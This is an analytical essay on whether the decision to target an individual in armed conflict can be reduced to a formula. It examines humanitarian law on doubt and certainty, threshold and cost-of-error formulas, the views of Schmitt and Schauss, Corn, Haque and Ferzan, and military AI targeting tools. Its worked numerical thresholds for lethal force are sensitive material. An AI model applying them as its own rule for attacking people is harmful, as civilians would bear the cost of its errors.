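# Can the decision to target an individual combatant be reduced to a formula?

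## What a targeting decision is and what a formula for it would have to do

The online casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines targeting as the use of force by a warring party against people or objects outside its control. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, limits whom a party may attack and by what means. A targeting decision is the decision to attack a particular person or object, together with the judgments that lead up to it.

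Armed forces now use software for parts of this work. Some programs find and score candidates for attack, and some weapons, once a person has activated them, select and strike targets without further human action. Their spread raises the question of whether a formula could make the decision to target an individual. A formula here means any procedure, fixed in advance, that takes in evidence about a person and returns "attack" or "do not attack". Programmers may write its rules by hand, or a machine-learning system may derive them from data. The question takes its wording from the ICRC, which wrote in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that the legal definitions of a combatant and a military objective "resist being entirely reduced to a quantitative formula". Others think that large parts of the task can be reduced to a formula quite well.

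### The questions inside the decision

An attacker who is considering one person has at least five questions to answer. Is this the person, or the kind of person, the attacker is looking for? Is that person a lawful target at this moment? Who else would the attack hurt? Would another weapon, time or method achieve the same result with less harm? If the law permits the attack, should it go ahead? Answering one question doesn't settle the others. For example, a sniper may correctly identify the officer he was sent to find, but he can't lawfully shoot if the officer is surrendering.

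Most of the legal detail concerns whether the person is a lawful target. In a war between states, members of a state's armed forces are combatants, and the enemy may attack them because they belong to those forces, whatever they are doing, even if they are asleep in their barracks. Medical staff and chaplains are the main exceptions.

Fighters are harder to identify in wars that involve insurgents or other non-state groups, which often have neither uniforms nor a membership roll. The ICRC's 2009 guidance on direct participation in hostilities, a set of recommendations rather than a treaty, therefore defines membership by function, so that a fighter is someone whose lasting role in an organised armed group is to take a direct part in hostilities. Someone the group has recruited, trained and equipped to fight counts as a fighter even before their first attack. The group's recruiters, financiers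 and propagandists do not count unless they also fight. An army cook is a combatant, while someone who only cooks for an insurgent group would, by the same reasoning, still be a civilian, even though their work would look much the same on camera.

Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. The guidance sets three conditions, all of which an act must meet:

- it is likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects;
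- the harm follows directly from the act, or from a coordinated operation of which the act is an integral part;
- its specific purpose is to cause that harm in support of one side and to the detriment of another.

A shopkeeper who telephones a mortar crew to direct its fire becomes a lawful target while he is doing so, and while he travels to and from the place where he makes the call. Afterwards he regains his protection from attack, though the police may still arrest him.

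Finally, nobody may attack a person who is *hors de combat*, French for "out of the fight". The term covers people who are in enemy hands, people who clearly express an intention to surrender, and people who cannot defend themselves because they are wounded, sick or unconscious. A soldier who lays down his rifle and raises his hands is *hors de combat* as long as he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape, but a badly wounded soldier who keeps shooting is not.

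Whether someone is a lawful target can depend on membership, a lasting role, a single act or a bodily condition, and some of these can change in seconds. A formula would need current evidence about each of them.

The rest falls under three rules. Distinction permits attacks only on lawful targets and never on civilians as such. An attacker in doubt about a person's status must presume that the person is a civilian, although how much doubt it takes is disputed. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. Precautions require the attacker to verify the target, choose means and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

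A worked example in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article that defends some uses of autonomous weapons, shows the difference between proportionality and precautions, which are easy to confuse. In the example, an enemy command centre has between five and ten civilians on its staff, and up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate. A guided bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons would kill the soldiers and, by mistake, three to five of the civilians. The bomb satisfies proportionality, but choosing it would be illegal because the attacker has a less harmful weapon available.

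That leaves the question of whether to attack at all. The law determines when an attack is permissible, but a permissible attack may still be a bad idea. A commander may prefer to follow a courier to the people he serves, or to save the missile for a more important target.

### How armed forces narrow the candidates

Large militaries spread these questions over many people and stages. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes NATO's targeting cycle as gradually narrowing a pool of candidates. NATO's political council first decides which sets of targets its staff may develop. Analysts then locate, identify and describe candidates, and those with a sufficient file go on a Candidate Target List. Reviewers check whether the intelligence is accurate and current, whether the candidate is a lawful military objective, and whether the rules of engagement (the military's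 own orders on when it may use force) allow an attack. Depending on the result, the candidate goes on the Joint Target List, the Restricted Target List or the No-Strike List.

Planners rank the remaining candidates by the commander's aims, work out which weapons would suit them and assess proportionality. Approved targets go on a Joint Prioritized Target List, which is passed to the units that will carry out the attacks. As a final check before firing, the crew must obtain positive identification, which means establishing that the person or object in view is the target on the list.

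Some targets appear too late for this process. Crews handle them with a shorter sequence (find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit, assess), applying the same kinds of criteria faster and often with less information. An example is an unknown person who walks into a drone's field of view.

On this account, the decision is spread across several steps, and software can take over one filter while people keep the others. Sari finds automated tools at every stage of the cycle but no existing system that runs all of it. He thinks judging how far to trust a piece of intelligence is among the hardest steps to automate.

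Most of the tools are decision-support systems, which identify, score or recommend targets for a human to decide on. Project Maven, an American programme, uses computer vision to detect and classify objects in drone video and satellite images. Israel's Habsora reportedly cross-references telephone, image and location data, for instance to check that a suspect telephone is at a particular address. An autonomous weapon system, by contrast, selects and engages targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. The Israeli Harpy is a munition that circles over an area, detects radar emissions and attacks when they match an entry in its library of hostile signatures.

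According to the ICRC, software that feeds information to a weapon does not make the weapon autonomous if a person still makes the targeting decision. The same classification program could therefore be used in a decision-support system, where its output is advice that a person may reject, or in an autonomous weapon, where its output triggers the strike. The distinction is less clear in practice because, as Sari notes, some support tools may leave the operator little to do except confirm.

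Sources also disagree about whether the simplest weapons count as autonomous. The ICRC counts landmines as crude autonomous weapons, but Sari excludes them because they react to whatever sets them off and choose nothing. Neither view requires artificial intelligence. The ICRC reports that militaries currently tend to use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and that a human operator supervises almost all of them. Their use against individual people is much less settled.

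### Three meanings of "formula"

People who argue about whether a formula could make a targeting decision do not always mean the same thing. An invented case helps to separate the meanings. A drone crew is watching a country road at dusk. The thermal camera shows someone carrying a long, thin object towards an army post. Two smaller figures follow about forty metres behind. Insurgents operate in the district, and farmers walk home along this road at this hour with their hoes. All the numbers below are also invented.

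A targeting formula could be a classifier that matches features to a target profile. In a 2019 discussion paper for the British organisation Article 36, Richard Moyes describes a target profile as a pattern of sensor data that is taken to represent a target. A weapon that uses one analyses its sensor data and applies force if the data fall within the profile and the system's other conditions hold. His simplest example is a mine with a spring that gives way under more than 10 kg. The designers intended it for soldiers, but a child or a goat can also weigh that much. Raising the threshold to 150 kg, as for an anti-vehicle mine, narrows the profile, but it still doesn't exactly match the set of things the user wants to hit.

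On the road, the profile might be "human figure carrying a rifle-shaped object", and the classifier would compute whether the image fits. It could misidentify the object, as the drone in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* does when it takes mops and brooms for rifles. Even a correct match would not establish that this person is a fighter, or a civilian who is taking part in hostilities now, because in some civil wars other civilians carry rifles too. The classifier also would not have computed anything about the two figures behind.

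**A probability joined to a threshold.** Here the output describes the person's legal status and not merely the resemblance between an image and a profile. The rule is:

attack only if P(lawful target | evidence) ≥ t

The left-hand side is the probability that the person is a lawful target, given everything known about him or her. The certainty threshold, t, is the minimum probability at which an attack is permissible. Besides the shape of the object, the evidence can now include the hour, the direction of travel and, say, an intercepted call about a weapons delivery. If the calculation gives 0.8, the rule permits an attack when t is 0.75 and forbids one when t is 0.9. The evidence is the same in both cases, so something other than the evidence has to determine t.

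The two kinds of formula are easy to confuse because a classifier usually has its own cut-off. A score of 0.95 for "rifle" may be compatible with a probability of 0.5 for "lawful target". The threshold rule also gives the same answer whether the road is empty or full of people, and it leaves out the possibility that soldiers at the post could stop the walker and look at what he is carrying.

**A complete procedure that also weighs harms and values.** This would have to answer all five questions. One simple way to write it is to compare the available actions: fire a missile, send a patrol, keep watching, do nothing. For an attack by some means *a*, let H(a) be the expected harm to civilians nearby and M(a) the expected military advantage. The procedure would permit the attack only if:

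1. P(lawful target | evidence) ≥ t;
2. H(a) ≤ k × M(a), where k fixes how much civilian harm a unit of advantage can justify;
3. no other feasible means offers a similar advantage with less civilian harm;
4. attacking serves the commander's purposes better than holding fire.

Suppose the walker has passed the threshold, the two figures behind are children, and a missile has a 0.3 chance of killing each of them. Then H is 0.6 expected deaths. If stopping one fighter counts as one unit of advantage, the missile meets the second condition if k is 1 and fails it if k is 0.5. Sending a patrol might bring H close to zero, but it would put the soldiers at more risk and there is some chance the walker would escape. Deciding whether the patrol offers "a similar advantage" would again require a number or a rule.

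The treaty uses the word "excessive" and gives no value for k. According to the ICRC's casebook, applying the rule inevitably involves a subjective assessment. The builders of a complete procedure would have to set k and t beforehand, along with a scale for military advantage and a ranking of the commander's purposes, and anticipate the facts that matter. If the long object is a pole with a white cloth at the end, the procedure gives the right answer only if the builders have provided for white flags and the camera can detect one at dusk.

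### The main answers

The ICRC holds that the decision as a whole cannot be reduced to a formula. It accepts that machines can carry out certain technical tasks, but says that deciding whether an attack is lawful takes human judgment in the particular context, for which humans remain accountable. It considers generalised target profiles especially unsuited to people because a person's status can change quickly and human behaviour varies without limit. It therefore wants states to agree a treaty that bans autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly. Moyes also favours a ban on systems that target people.

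*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* is far more optimistic about what machines can do. Where soldiers wear uniforms, it treats much of distinction as object recognition. It also notes that the law protects those who *clearly* express an intention to surrender, through signs that software can learn to recognise, such as raised hands. Where fighters wear no uniform, the key questions will often be whether a person is armed and where the weapon is pointing. The article concedes that a lookout, or someone laying a roadside bomb, may be hard to detect. It leaves proportionality and the choice of weapon to the commander, so it argues mainly for the classifier rather than for a complete procedure.

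Sari asks which parts of identifying and verifying a target fall to the operator and which to the system. Some critics object on moral grounds that no one may leave the killing of a person to a formula, even one that always gave the correct answer.

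## How certain the law requires an attacker to be

A rule that permits an attack once the probability reaches a threshold, t, needs a value for t, and no treaty provides one. Additional Protocol I of 1977, a supplement to the Geneva Conventions that contains most of the modern rules on attacks, comes closest to doing so. The United States is not among the more than 170 states that have ratified the protocol, but it accepts many of the same rules as customary law, which develops from the consistent practice of states.

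### Doubt and feasibility

Under Article 50(1) of the protocol, if it is doubtful whether a person is a civilian, that person "shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that they may lawfully attack the target.

Read literally, Article 50(1) would forbid an attack whenever the attacker had any doubt about whether the target was a civilian. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject that reading because it contradicts how states have long fought. They ask instead how much doubt is too much. During the drafting of the protocol between 1974 and 1977, Australia proposed that the presumption of civilian status should last until someone had established the person's status. Belgium and the United Kingdom proposed that it should last until there were reasonable grounds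 to suppose that the person was about to commit a hostile act. The conference rejected both amendments and did not specify how much doubt was allowed.

The delegates changed "presumed" to "considered" to avoid confusion with a separate presumption about prisoners of war. Three participants in the conference, Bothe, Partsch and Solf, later wrote that this made no substantive difference. In Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), the West Point law professors Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts argue that it did. Lawyers associate a presumption with burdens and standards of proof, and Nasu and Watts think the delegates wanted something less legalistic that a soldier could apply in combat.

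The agreed minimum is that attackers must act honestly on the information they have, and that mere speculation is not enough. This standard doesn't establish whether a probability of 0.8 is enough for the drone crew on the country road.

A 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons defines feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" in all the circumstances at the time, humanitarian and military. Several states, including the United Kingdom and France, adopted this definition when they ratified Additional Protocol I. The drafters had considered "reasonable" instead of "feasible", but some delegates thought it too subjective. According to a Dutch military manual, the duty depends in practice on the commander's freedom to choose weapons and methods and on the available intelligence and time. Danger to the attacker's own troops also counts, though Schmitt and Schauss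 reject the view that any added danger excuses the attacker from a precaution.

A single threshold can't represent both provisions. As Schmitt and Schauss read them, an attacker who is certain enough to attack must still use any feasible means to settle remaining doubt that is more than speculative. Suppose t is 0.9 and the evidence about the man on the road has reached 0.93. The crew must circle again if the drone can do so and a minute's delay would do no harm, but not if the man is about to throw a grenade into the army post, even though the probability is 0.93 in both cases. A formula for Article 57 would need estimates of what another look might reveal and what harm the delay might cause, and the rule P ≥ t includes neither.

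### How states read "doubt"

The British reading is among the most permissive. Under the United Kingdom's military manual, a person whose status is uncertain must be treated as a civilian only if "substantial doubt" remains after the commander has assessed the information available from all sources. The rule also does not override the commander's duty to protect his troops or "to preserve the military situation". The United Kingdom made a statement to the same effect when it ratified the protocol in 1998. Schmitt and Schauss observe that these qualifications make the threshold of doubt depend partly on military circumstances. A 0.2 chance that the man on the road is a farmer might count as substantial doubt on a quiet evening but not during an assault on the post.

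Other countries reach a similar position in different ways. Under the Norwegian manual, an attacker weighs the doubt against the importance of the attack and the consequences of not attacking. The Danish manual has a separate section on cases where the presumption of civilian status does not apply. A group of experts who restated the law of air and missile warfare concluded that doubt bars an attack if it would make a reasonable attacker in similar circumstances hold back. This test does not define when a reasonable attacker would do so.

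The United States long rejected the presumption of civilian status. In the first edition of its *Law of War Manual*, issued in 2015, the Defense Department denied that customary law contained any such presumption. It warned that the presumption would demand more certainty than the realities of war allow and could encourage fighters to hide among civilians.

The department reversed its position on 31 July 2023. Under the revised text, commanders must presume that a person is protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are a military objective. A footnote cautions against reading this as courtroom rules of evidence. In Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*, Caroline Krass, then the department's general counsel, called the presumption a legal duty and added that commanders could still make timely decisions based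 on good-faith assessments of what they knew.

Nasu and Watts objected in Articles of War that the revision goes beyond Additional Protocol I, because the American presumption applies from the outset, not only in cases of doubt. A lawyer who had advised on targets made a more practical complaint in the same series as Articles of War's *2023 DOD Manual Revision* piece on practical concerns. The lawyer argued that there is almost always some doubt about a target, and that advisers must now tell a commander to presume the person is a civilian without being able to say how much certainty overcomes the presumption. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, likewise found the changes significant but confusing to implement.

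The practical complaint seems to me an accurate description of the text, and it would have been equally accurate before 2023. A presumption sets the answer when there is no evidence, but it doesn't set how much evidence is needed to change that answer. In the threshold rule, this makes "do not attack" the default output but leaves the value of t unspecified.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since dismantled the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm, as ProPublica's *Empty Seat* reported. Its design included advisers in the regional commands and a centre for strike data. Closing the programme may make the duty harder to carry out, but does not by itself change the legal standard.

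### Reasonable certainty and near certainty

Armed forces state the required certainty in words rather than numbers. Before an attack, American forces require positive identification, which they define as "reasonable certainty" that the object of attack is a legitimate military target. Israel's own account of the 2014 Gaza conflict used the same phrase, stating that its forces attacked individuals only when there was reasonable certainty that those individuals belonged to organised armed groups or were civilians taking a direct part in hostilities.

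The same phrase can stand for different degrees of certainty. According to Just Security's *"Reasonable Certainty" vs "Near Certainty" in Military Targeting*, reasonable certainty can mean anything from "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard in some American civil cases, to something close to proof beyond reasonable doubt, the criminal standard. Schmitt and Schauss think the word "positive" in "positive identification" misleads soldiers into believing that the law sets a fixed threshold. Commanders also write positive identification into their rules of engagement as a matter of policy, and sometimes demand more than the law does.

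"Near certainty" comes from American policy. In 2013 the Obama administration adopted it for counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities. Officials had to be nearly certain that the target was present and that the strike would not injure or kill non-combatants. The Trump administration reportedly lowered the standard for the target's presence to reasonable certainty but kept near certainty for the safety of civilians.

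An official could report near certainty that a named man is in a house while being close to guessing whether he is a lawful target. Suppose analysts are 95% sure that he is there and 60% sure that he is a fighter, and that anyone they have mistaken for him would be a civilian. The chance that the person they are about to kill is a lawful target is then 0.95 × 0.6, or 57%.

Just Security gives the example of a building full of enemy fighters where a particular commander may or may not be present. The law does not forbid attacking the group even if he is probably elsewhere, because every member is a lawful target. Lowering the standard for his presence is therefore a policy choice. The 2013 policy did not specify how sure officials had to be that a person was a lawful target; subordinate military rules did. Arguably, the requirement of near certainty that a strike would spare civilians covered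 this too, since meeting it meant being nearly certain that the target was not a civilian.

The ICRC's 2009 guidance instead ties the standard to "the level of certainty that can reasonably be achieved in the circumstances". The attacker has to consider the available intelligence, the urgency, and the harm that a mistake would do to the attacker's forces or to protected people. Taken alone, this wording would allow a unit with a poor camera and no time to attack at a certainty of 0.3 if it could reach no higher. But the ICRC's study of customary law requires "sufficient indications to warrant an attack", so some minimum applies however little the attacker can find out. The study doesn't quantify that minimum either.

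Experts disagree in a similar way about uncertain harm to bystanders. Schmitt and Schauss would discount the harm by its probability, which is how the road example gave 0.6 expected deaths for the missile. Most of the experts behind the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a restatement of the law for cyber operations, would instead count reasonably expected harm in full and ignore speculative harm. The experts on air and missile warfare understood "expected" to mean more likely than not. Neither child's death is expected on that test, since each has a probability of 0.3. But if the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one child dies is 0.51. Anyone programming a proportionality formula would have to choose between these methods before setting an exchange rate between civilian harm and military advantage.

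### Graded standards and a flexible one

A fixed standard would at least tell soldiers and investigators what the law expects. Corn (2012), in *Targeting, Command Judgment, and a Proposed Quantum of Information Component*, tries to keep that benefit without applying one level to every attack. He borrows from the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. American courts let a police officer pat down a suspect on less information than an officer needs to search a home, because the greater intrusion requires more justification. Corn replaces the severity of the intrusion with the consequences of a mistaken attack. As Schmitt and Schauss summarise them, his proposed levels are:

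| What the attacker wants to attack | Information required |
|---|---|
| Presumptive enemy targets, such as military personnel and equipment | Reasonable suspicion |
| Objects normally used for civilian purposes | Probable cause |
| Civilians taking a direct part in hostilities | Preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) |
| Unconventional targets outside an area of active hostilities | Clear and convincing evidence |

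These levels are lower than they may sound, because American courts do not require the police to show that a suspicion is more likely right than wrong, and probable cause can also be met at less than even odds. Corn would therefore let an attacker with quite limited information fire on someone who looks like an enemy soldier. He does not claim that police law should govern the battlefield or that his levels would remove subjective judgment.

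John Merriam, a US Army officer quoted in Just Security, thinks it is a mistake to quantify the standard. In his view, the law requires a reasonable decision, not a specific amount of evidence. He even objects to the phrase "reasonable certainty" because it turns a flexible standard into a level of certainty. A senior commander with ample information and time may need to be almost certain, while a soldier or small-unit leader with little of either may reasonably act on much less certainty.

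Schmitt and Schauss also favour flexibility, but they write it as a formula. An attack on a doubtful target is lawful, on their account, when

VDE × PDE > VUH × PUH

The left side is the military value of the attack multiplied by the chance that the attack achieves its purpose. The right side is the harm of hitting the wrong person or object multiplied by the chance of doing so. These probabilities break down further: PDE = PTI × PKD × NKD, and PUH = PTM × PKD. The factors are easiest to follow in the paper's example of an insurgent commander who may be inside a building.

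- **VDE** is the value of the desired effect, such as disrupting the insurgents' command. The value depends on the situation, so it falls if they have a backup system or are already retreating in disarray.
- **PTI** is the probability that the attacker has identified the target correctly. Live video of the commander entering the building supports a higher figure than an informant's report from several days ago.
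- **PKD** is the probability that the strike kills or damages what it hits. It depends on the weapon, the building materials and where in the building the person is.
- **NKD** is the strength of the link between the death and the desired effect. It is low if the group will soon find an able replacement, unless the attacker only needs a short disruption.
- **VUH** is the value attributed to the unintended harm if the target turns out to be a civilian or a civilian object.
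- **PTM** is the probability of that mistake, which Schmitt and Schauss describe as the reverse side of PTI.

For an attack on a person, PKD is usually the same on both sides, because a civilian is as easy to kill as a fighter. It may differ for objects, since a bomb chosen for a hardened bunker will do more damage to an ordinary house than to the bunker.

Schmitt and Schauss give no numbers, so these are invented. Let VUH be 5, PKD 0.9 and NKD 0.8, and suppose the attacker is 60% sure of the identification (a PTI of 0.6). If the target is a leader worth 10, the left side comes to 4.32 and the right side to 1.8, so the attack is lawful under the formula. If the target is an ordinary fighter worth 1, the left side falls to 0.43 and the attack is unlawful. Solving for PTI shows that the attacker would need to be about 86% sure to attack the fighter lawfully and about 38% sure to attack the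 leader.

The figure for the leader would allow an attack on someone who is probably a civilian, which I find hard to reconcile with a rule that treats people as civilians in case of doubt. Adil Haque, a legal scholar who argues partly on moral grounds, would always require at least a reasonable belief that the person is a combatant. Attacks on probable civilians are allowed whenever VDE × NKD is greater than VUH, so the result doesn't depend on an odd choice of numbers.

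Schmitt and Schauss would probably reply that nobody should do this arithmetic. They call the formula a "cognitive framework", say that the value of an attack's effect cannot be expressed mathematically, and warn against reducing targeting to "mechanical deterministic calculations". They don't specify the threshold, leaving it to the reasonable commander. This is a fair defence of the formula as a checklist of things to consider, but it means the commander's judgment has to exclude the bad answers that the inequality allows.

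### A patrol under fire and a strike planned for weeks

Suppose a patrol comes under fire from a line of trees, and a man runs out holding something dark. Corn cites a US Marine commander who told his troops that they had about three seconds to decide in a case like this, one to ask whether they could shoot and two to ask whether they should.

A fixed certainty threshold of 0.95 would probably forbid the soldier to fire, even if the man is about to kill someone. A threshold of 0.5 would let the soldier defend the patrol, but it would also let officials who have weeks to decide kill people on slightly more than 50% certainty.

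Corn's levels avoid that dilemma, but the soldier has to know which one applies. If the enemy is a regular army and the man appears to belong to it, reasonable suspicion is enough. Corn requires a higher level if the man may be a farmer who has joined the fighting, or one who is running away from it. The soldier doesn't know which of these the man is. Corn could answer that commanders usually know what kind of enemy they face and can tell their troops beforehand, though that helps less in an insurgency than in a conventional war. Merriam's approach fits the soldier's position better because it requires only what is reasonable in three seconds, but it doesn't settle whether to shoot.

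Suppose analysts have spent three weeks watching a man in a town far from any fighting, and they believe he commands an insurgent cell. He leaves his house every morning, so there will be another opportunity to strike tomorrow. Corn would require clear and convincing evidence, and Merriam something close to certainty. Just Security argues that in such cases the law itself may require near certainty, regardless of current policy, because a high level of certainty is feasible when the attacker has time, intelligence and several chances to strike.

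The targeting inequality in Schmitt and Schauss is less helpful here because it doesn't include time, so a valuable enough target could satisfy it on the first day of surveillance with the same 0.4 as on the twenty-first. Any requirement to wait has to come from the separate duty to take feasible precautions. Schmitt and Schauss also give a formula for feasibility, under which a precaution is not feasible if its military disadvantages, discounted by their likelihood, are excessive relative to the risk to civilians. Another day of watching brings little military disadvantage when the man will be there tomorrow, so the attackers must keep watching.

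The two cases are strong evidence against requiring one fixed level of certainty. Corn and Merriam differ less than they seem to, since both demand more certainty from the planners than from the patrol, and Just Security regards Corn's proposal as close to its own sliding scale. I think Merriam describes the current law better, because the ICRC and the national manuals also make the required certainty depend on circumstances. Corn is proposing something the law should adopt. His levels would be most useful after an attack, when an investigator needs a firmer standard than "reasonable in the circumstances" to judge it.

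### What this means for software

Soldiers can apply a standard without turning it into a number, but a program that attacks when a probability is high enough needs a numerical threshold set in advance. Decision-support software often needs one too. If it shows an analyst only the candidates who score above 0.8, it has already filtered people by that threshold, even though the analyst makes the final decision.

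A cautious developer could set t at the highest level that any foreseeable situation would require. The system would then rarely break the rule on doubt, but it would be of little use to the patrol. Alternatively, a commander could set t for each mission. This keeps the legal judgment with a person, but the value is suitable only while circumstances resemble those the commander had in mind. A value chosen for a firefight is too low ten minutes after the shooting stops, because there is then time to look again.

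The most ambitious option is to have the program calculate t from the situation. It would need figures for urgency, the danger to friendly troops, the target's military value and the harm of a mistake, and, because of the duty to verify, a rule for when to stop gathering evidence. Legal sources mention most of these considerations but don't assign them numbers. The builders would therefore have to choose the values, which the program would then apply to people the builders had never seen.

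The question is becoming more pressing because the US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. According to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new text envisages systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions that use AI but doesn't provide them.

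## Setting a probability threshold by weighing the costs of error

One way to choose a threshold is to compare how bad it would be to kill a civilian with how bad it would be to spare a fighter who then harms someone. If the severity of both mistakes can be measured on the same scale, the threshold follows from simple arithmetic.

Let p be the probability that the person is a lawful target. Let B be the harm that the attack prevents if he is one, and L the moral cost of killing him if he is a civilian. Holding fire counts as zero. The attack then has a chance p of gaining B and a chance 1 − p of costing L, so its expected value is pB − (1 − p)L. The rule is to attack only if this is positive:

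pB > (1 − p)L

Adding pL to both sides gives p(L + B) > L, and therefore

p > L / (L + B)

The right-hand side is the threshold, t. Only the ratio of L to B matters, so both can be measured in lives or any other shared unit. If B equals L, t is 0.5. If killing a civilian is nine times as bad as preventing the harm is good (L = 9B), t is 0.9. If the attack would prevent four times as much harm as a wrongful killing would cause (B = 4L), t is 0.2.

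The targeting inequality in Schmitt and Schauss is the same formula with more terms. For an attack on a person, VDE × NKD replaces B and VUH replaces L, which is why the threshold was lower for the insurgent leader than for the ordinary fighter.

B also depends on what else the attacker could do. Suppose the man on the country road would cause 10 units of harm if he is a fighter, and L is also 10. If the only alternative to a missile is to do nothing, t is 0.5. But if a patrol could stop him seven times out of ten, and would not hurt him if he is a farmer, the missile prevents only 3 more units of harm on average than the patrol would, and t rises to 10/13, or 0.77. This ignores the danger to the patrol. A program that compares attacking only with doing nothing will set its threshold too low whenever a gentler option exists.

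The result for B = 4L is the troubling one. If L is one life and a fighter on the road would kill four soldiers, the formula permits the attack at a p of 0.25. Over 100 such cases, the crew would kill 75 civilians and 25 fighters, and save 100 soldiers. The total favours attacking, although three-quarters of the people killed would be civilians.

### Haque's objection to balancing

Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, calls this reasoning the Balancing Approach and argues that leading states, scholars and practitioners have adopted it. He thinks it overlooks two moral asymmetries. Killing someone is worse than letting someone die, and killing a civilian intentionally is worse than killing one unintentionally. A crew that spares a fighter lets the soldiers die, whereas a crew that fires on a farmer kills him, and aims at him, even if it hopes he is a fighter. The Balancing Approach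 treats these deaths as equally bad, so Haque argues it would in many situations let soldiers intentionally kill people who are probably or even almost certainly civilians.

His alternative is deontological, meaning it holds that some acts are wrong even when they would produce a better overall outcome. Under it, a soldier may not attack someone he believes to be a civilian, or someone he does not reasonably believe to be a combatant. As Schmitt and Schauss describe the standard, the evidence that the person is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence that he is protected, and must be substantial enough to justify forming a belief rather than suspending judgment.

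The formula does not include the requirement that the evidence be substantial. An analyst might reach a p of 0.8 after a single anonymous telephone call or after three weeks of surveillance. The formula gives the same result in both cases, while Haque could allow a belief in the second case but not in the first.

Above this minimum, the certainty Haque requires varies with the harm an error would cause. In one of his examples, a soldier watches three armed men. If they pose no immediate threat to anyone, the soldier must be reasonably convinced that they are insurgents. If they seem about to attack a similar number of soldiers or civilians, he needs only to be reasonably confident. If they seem about to attack a substantially larger number, reasonable belief is enough. For a planned killing of someone who poses no immediate threat, Haque requires conclusive reason to believe that the person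 is a combatant, except in rare cases.

Soldiers must also accept danger to themselves to reach the required certainty, whereas the formula treats p as given. If they will not or cannot accept that danger, they must hold their fire. They owe civilians further precautions unless these would add substantially more risk to the soldiers than they would remove from the civilians. If walking closer raised a soldier's chance of dying by 0.02 and cut a civilian's by 0.10, he would have to walk closer.

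### Whether a heavier weight answers him

A defender of the formula could reply that Haque has shown only that L was too low. If killing is worse than letting die, the defender can multiply L by a weight, w, so that the threshold becomes wL/(wL + B). When B = 4L, a weight of 10 raises the threshold to 10/14, or about 0.71, and the crew may no longer fire at someone who is probably a farmer.

| Harm prevented by the attack | Threshold, no extra weight | Threshold, weight of 10 | Weight of 10 plus a floor at 0.5 |
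|---|---|---|---|
| B = L | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| B = 4L | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| B = 10L | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B = 40L | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

This answers part of the objection. A weight is a reasonable way to express the idea that killing is worse than letting die, and Haque himself uses that idea to raise the required certainty above his minimum. But no finite weight keeps the threshold at or above that minimum in every case. When the suspected fighter might kill 40 people, the threshold is back at 0.2. A larger weight only moves the problem to larger values of B, and it makes the threshold too strict in ordinary cases. With a weight of 1,000, a soldier who was 99% certain that someone was about to kill four people could not shoot, because the threshold would be 1,000/1,004, or about 99.6%.

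The last column adds a floor, so the crew may never fire unless p is above 0.5, whatever B is. This is close to the structure of Haque's view, and it is still a formula that a programmer could write in one line. But it leaves out the requirement for substantial evidence, which would need a separate measure of how much evidence supports p.

Schmitt and Schauss reject Haque's account because it brings ideas from moral philosophy into the law. They prefer balancing because the law already accepts it in the rule of proportionality. The analogy is weaker than it looks because proportionality covers people whom an attack harms incidentally, such as the two children behind the man on the road. The question here is whether the crew may aim at the man himself, and Haque considers that difference one of the two that matter most.

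In Just Security's *Ambiguity in the Conduct of Hostilities*, Haque applied his standard to a real strike. In September 2015, aircraft of the coalition fighting the Islamic State group destroyed the homes of the Razzo family in Mosul, Iraq, and killed four people. Intelligence reports, the latest from August, had placed the group in a building next door. Drones filmed the homes for a total of 95 minutes over three days. The footage showed unarmed men opening a gate for cars. In its report, the coalition interpreted this as "access control" and added that the absence of weapons was not unusual, since the group tended to hide them.

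Haque objects that men opening a gate are as consistent with a family home as with a headquarters. Evidence that is equally likely on both hypotheses leaves p unchanged, however many minutes of it there are. He concludes that the evidence fell short of his minimum, which he now describes as a reasonable belief resting on a clear preponderance of reliable evidence. He also points out that the report never identified the military value the homes were supposed to have, so the formula has no value for B. Because parts of the report remain secret, Haque does not declare the strike unlawful.

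### Evidence instead of belief

Ferzan (2019), in *Deontological Distinction in War*, keeps Haque's idea of a minimum but removes the soldier's belief from it, arguing that relying on beliefs creates conceptual and practical problems. She instead uses preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not), which is the threshold the formula gives when B equals L. Ferzan thinks this strikes the right balance between the values at stake without considering how many people are on each side, so the prospect of saving 40 soldiers would not lower the threshold to 0.02.

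Her standard suits software better. A program can compute whether the evidence favours one conclusion, but it is unclear what it would mean for a program to reasonably believe that a man is a fighter. Her standard also protects civilians less. If p were 0.51 for each target, 49 of every 100 people attacked would be civilians, and Haque's "clear" preponderance seems designed to exclude such cases.

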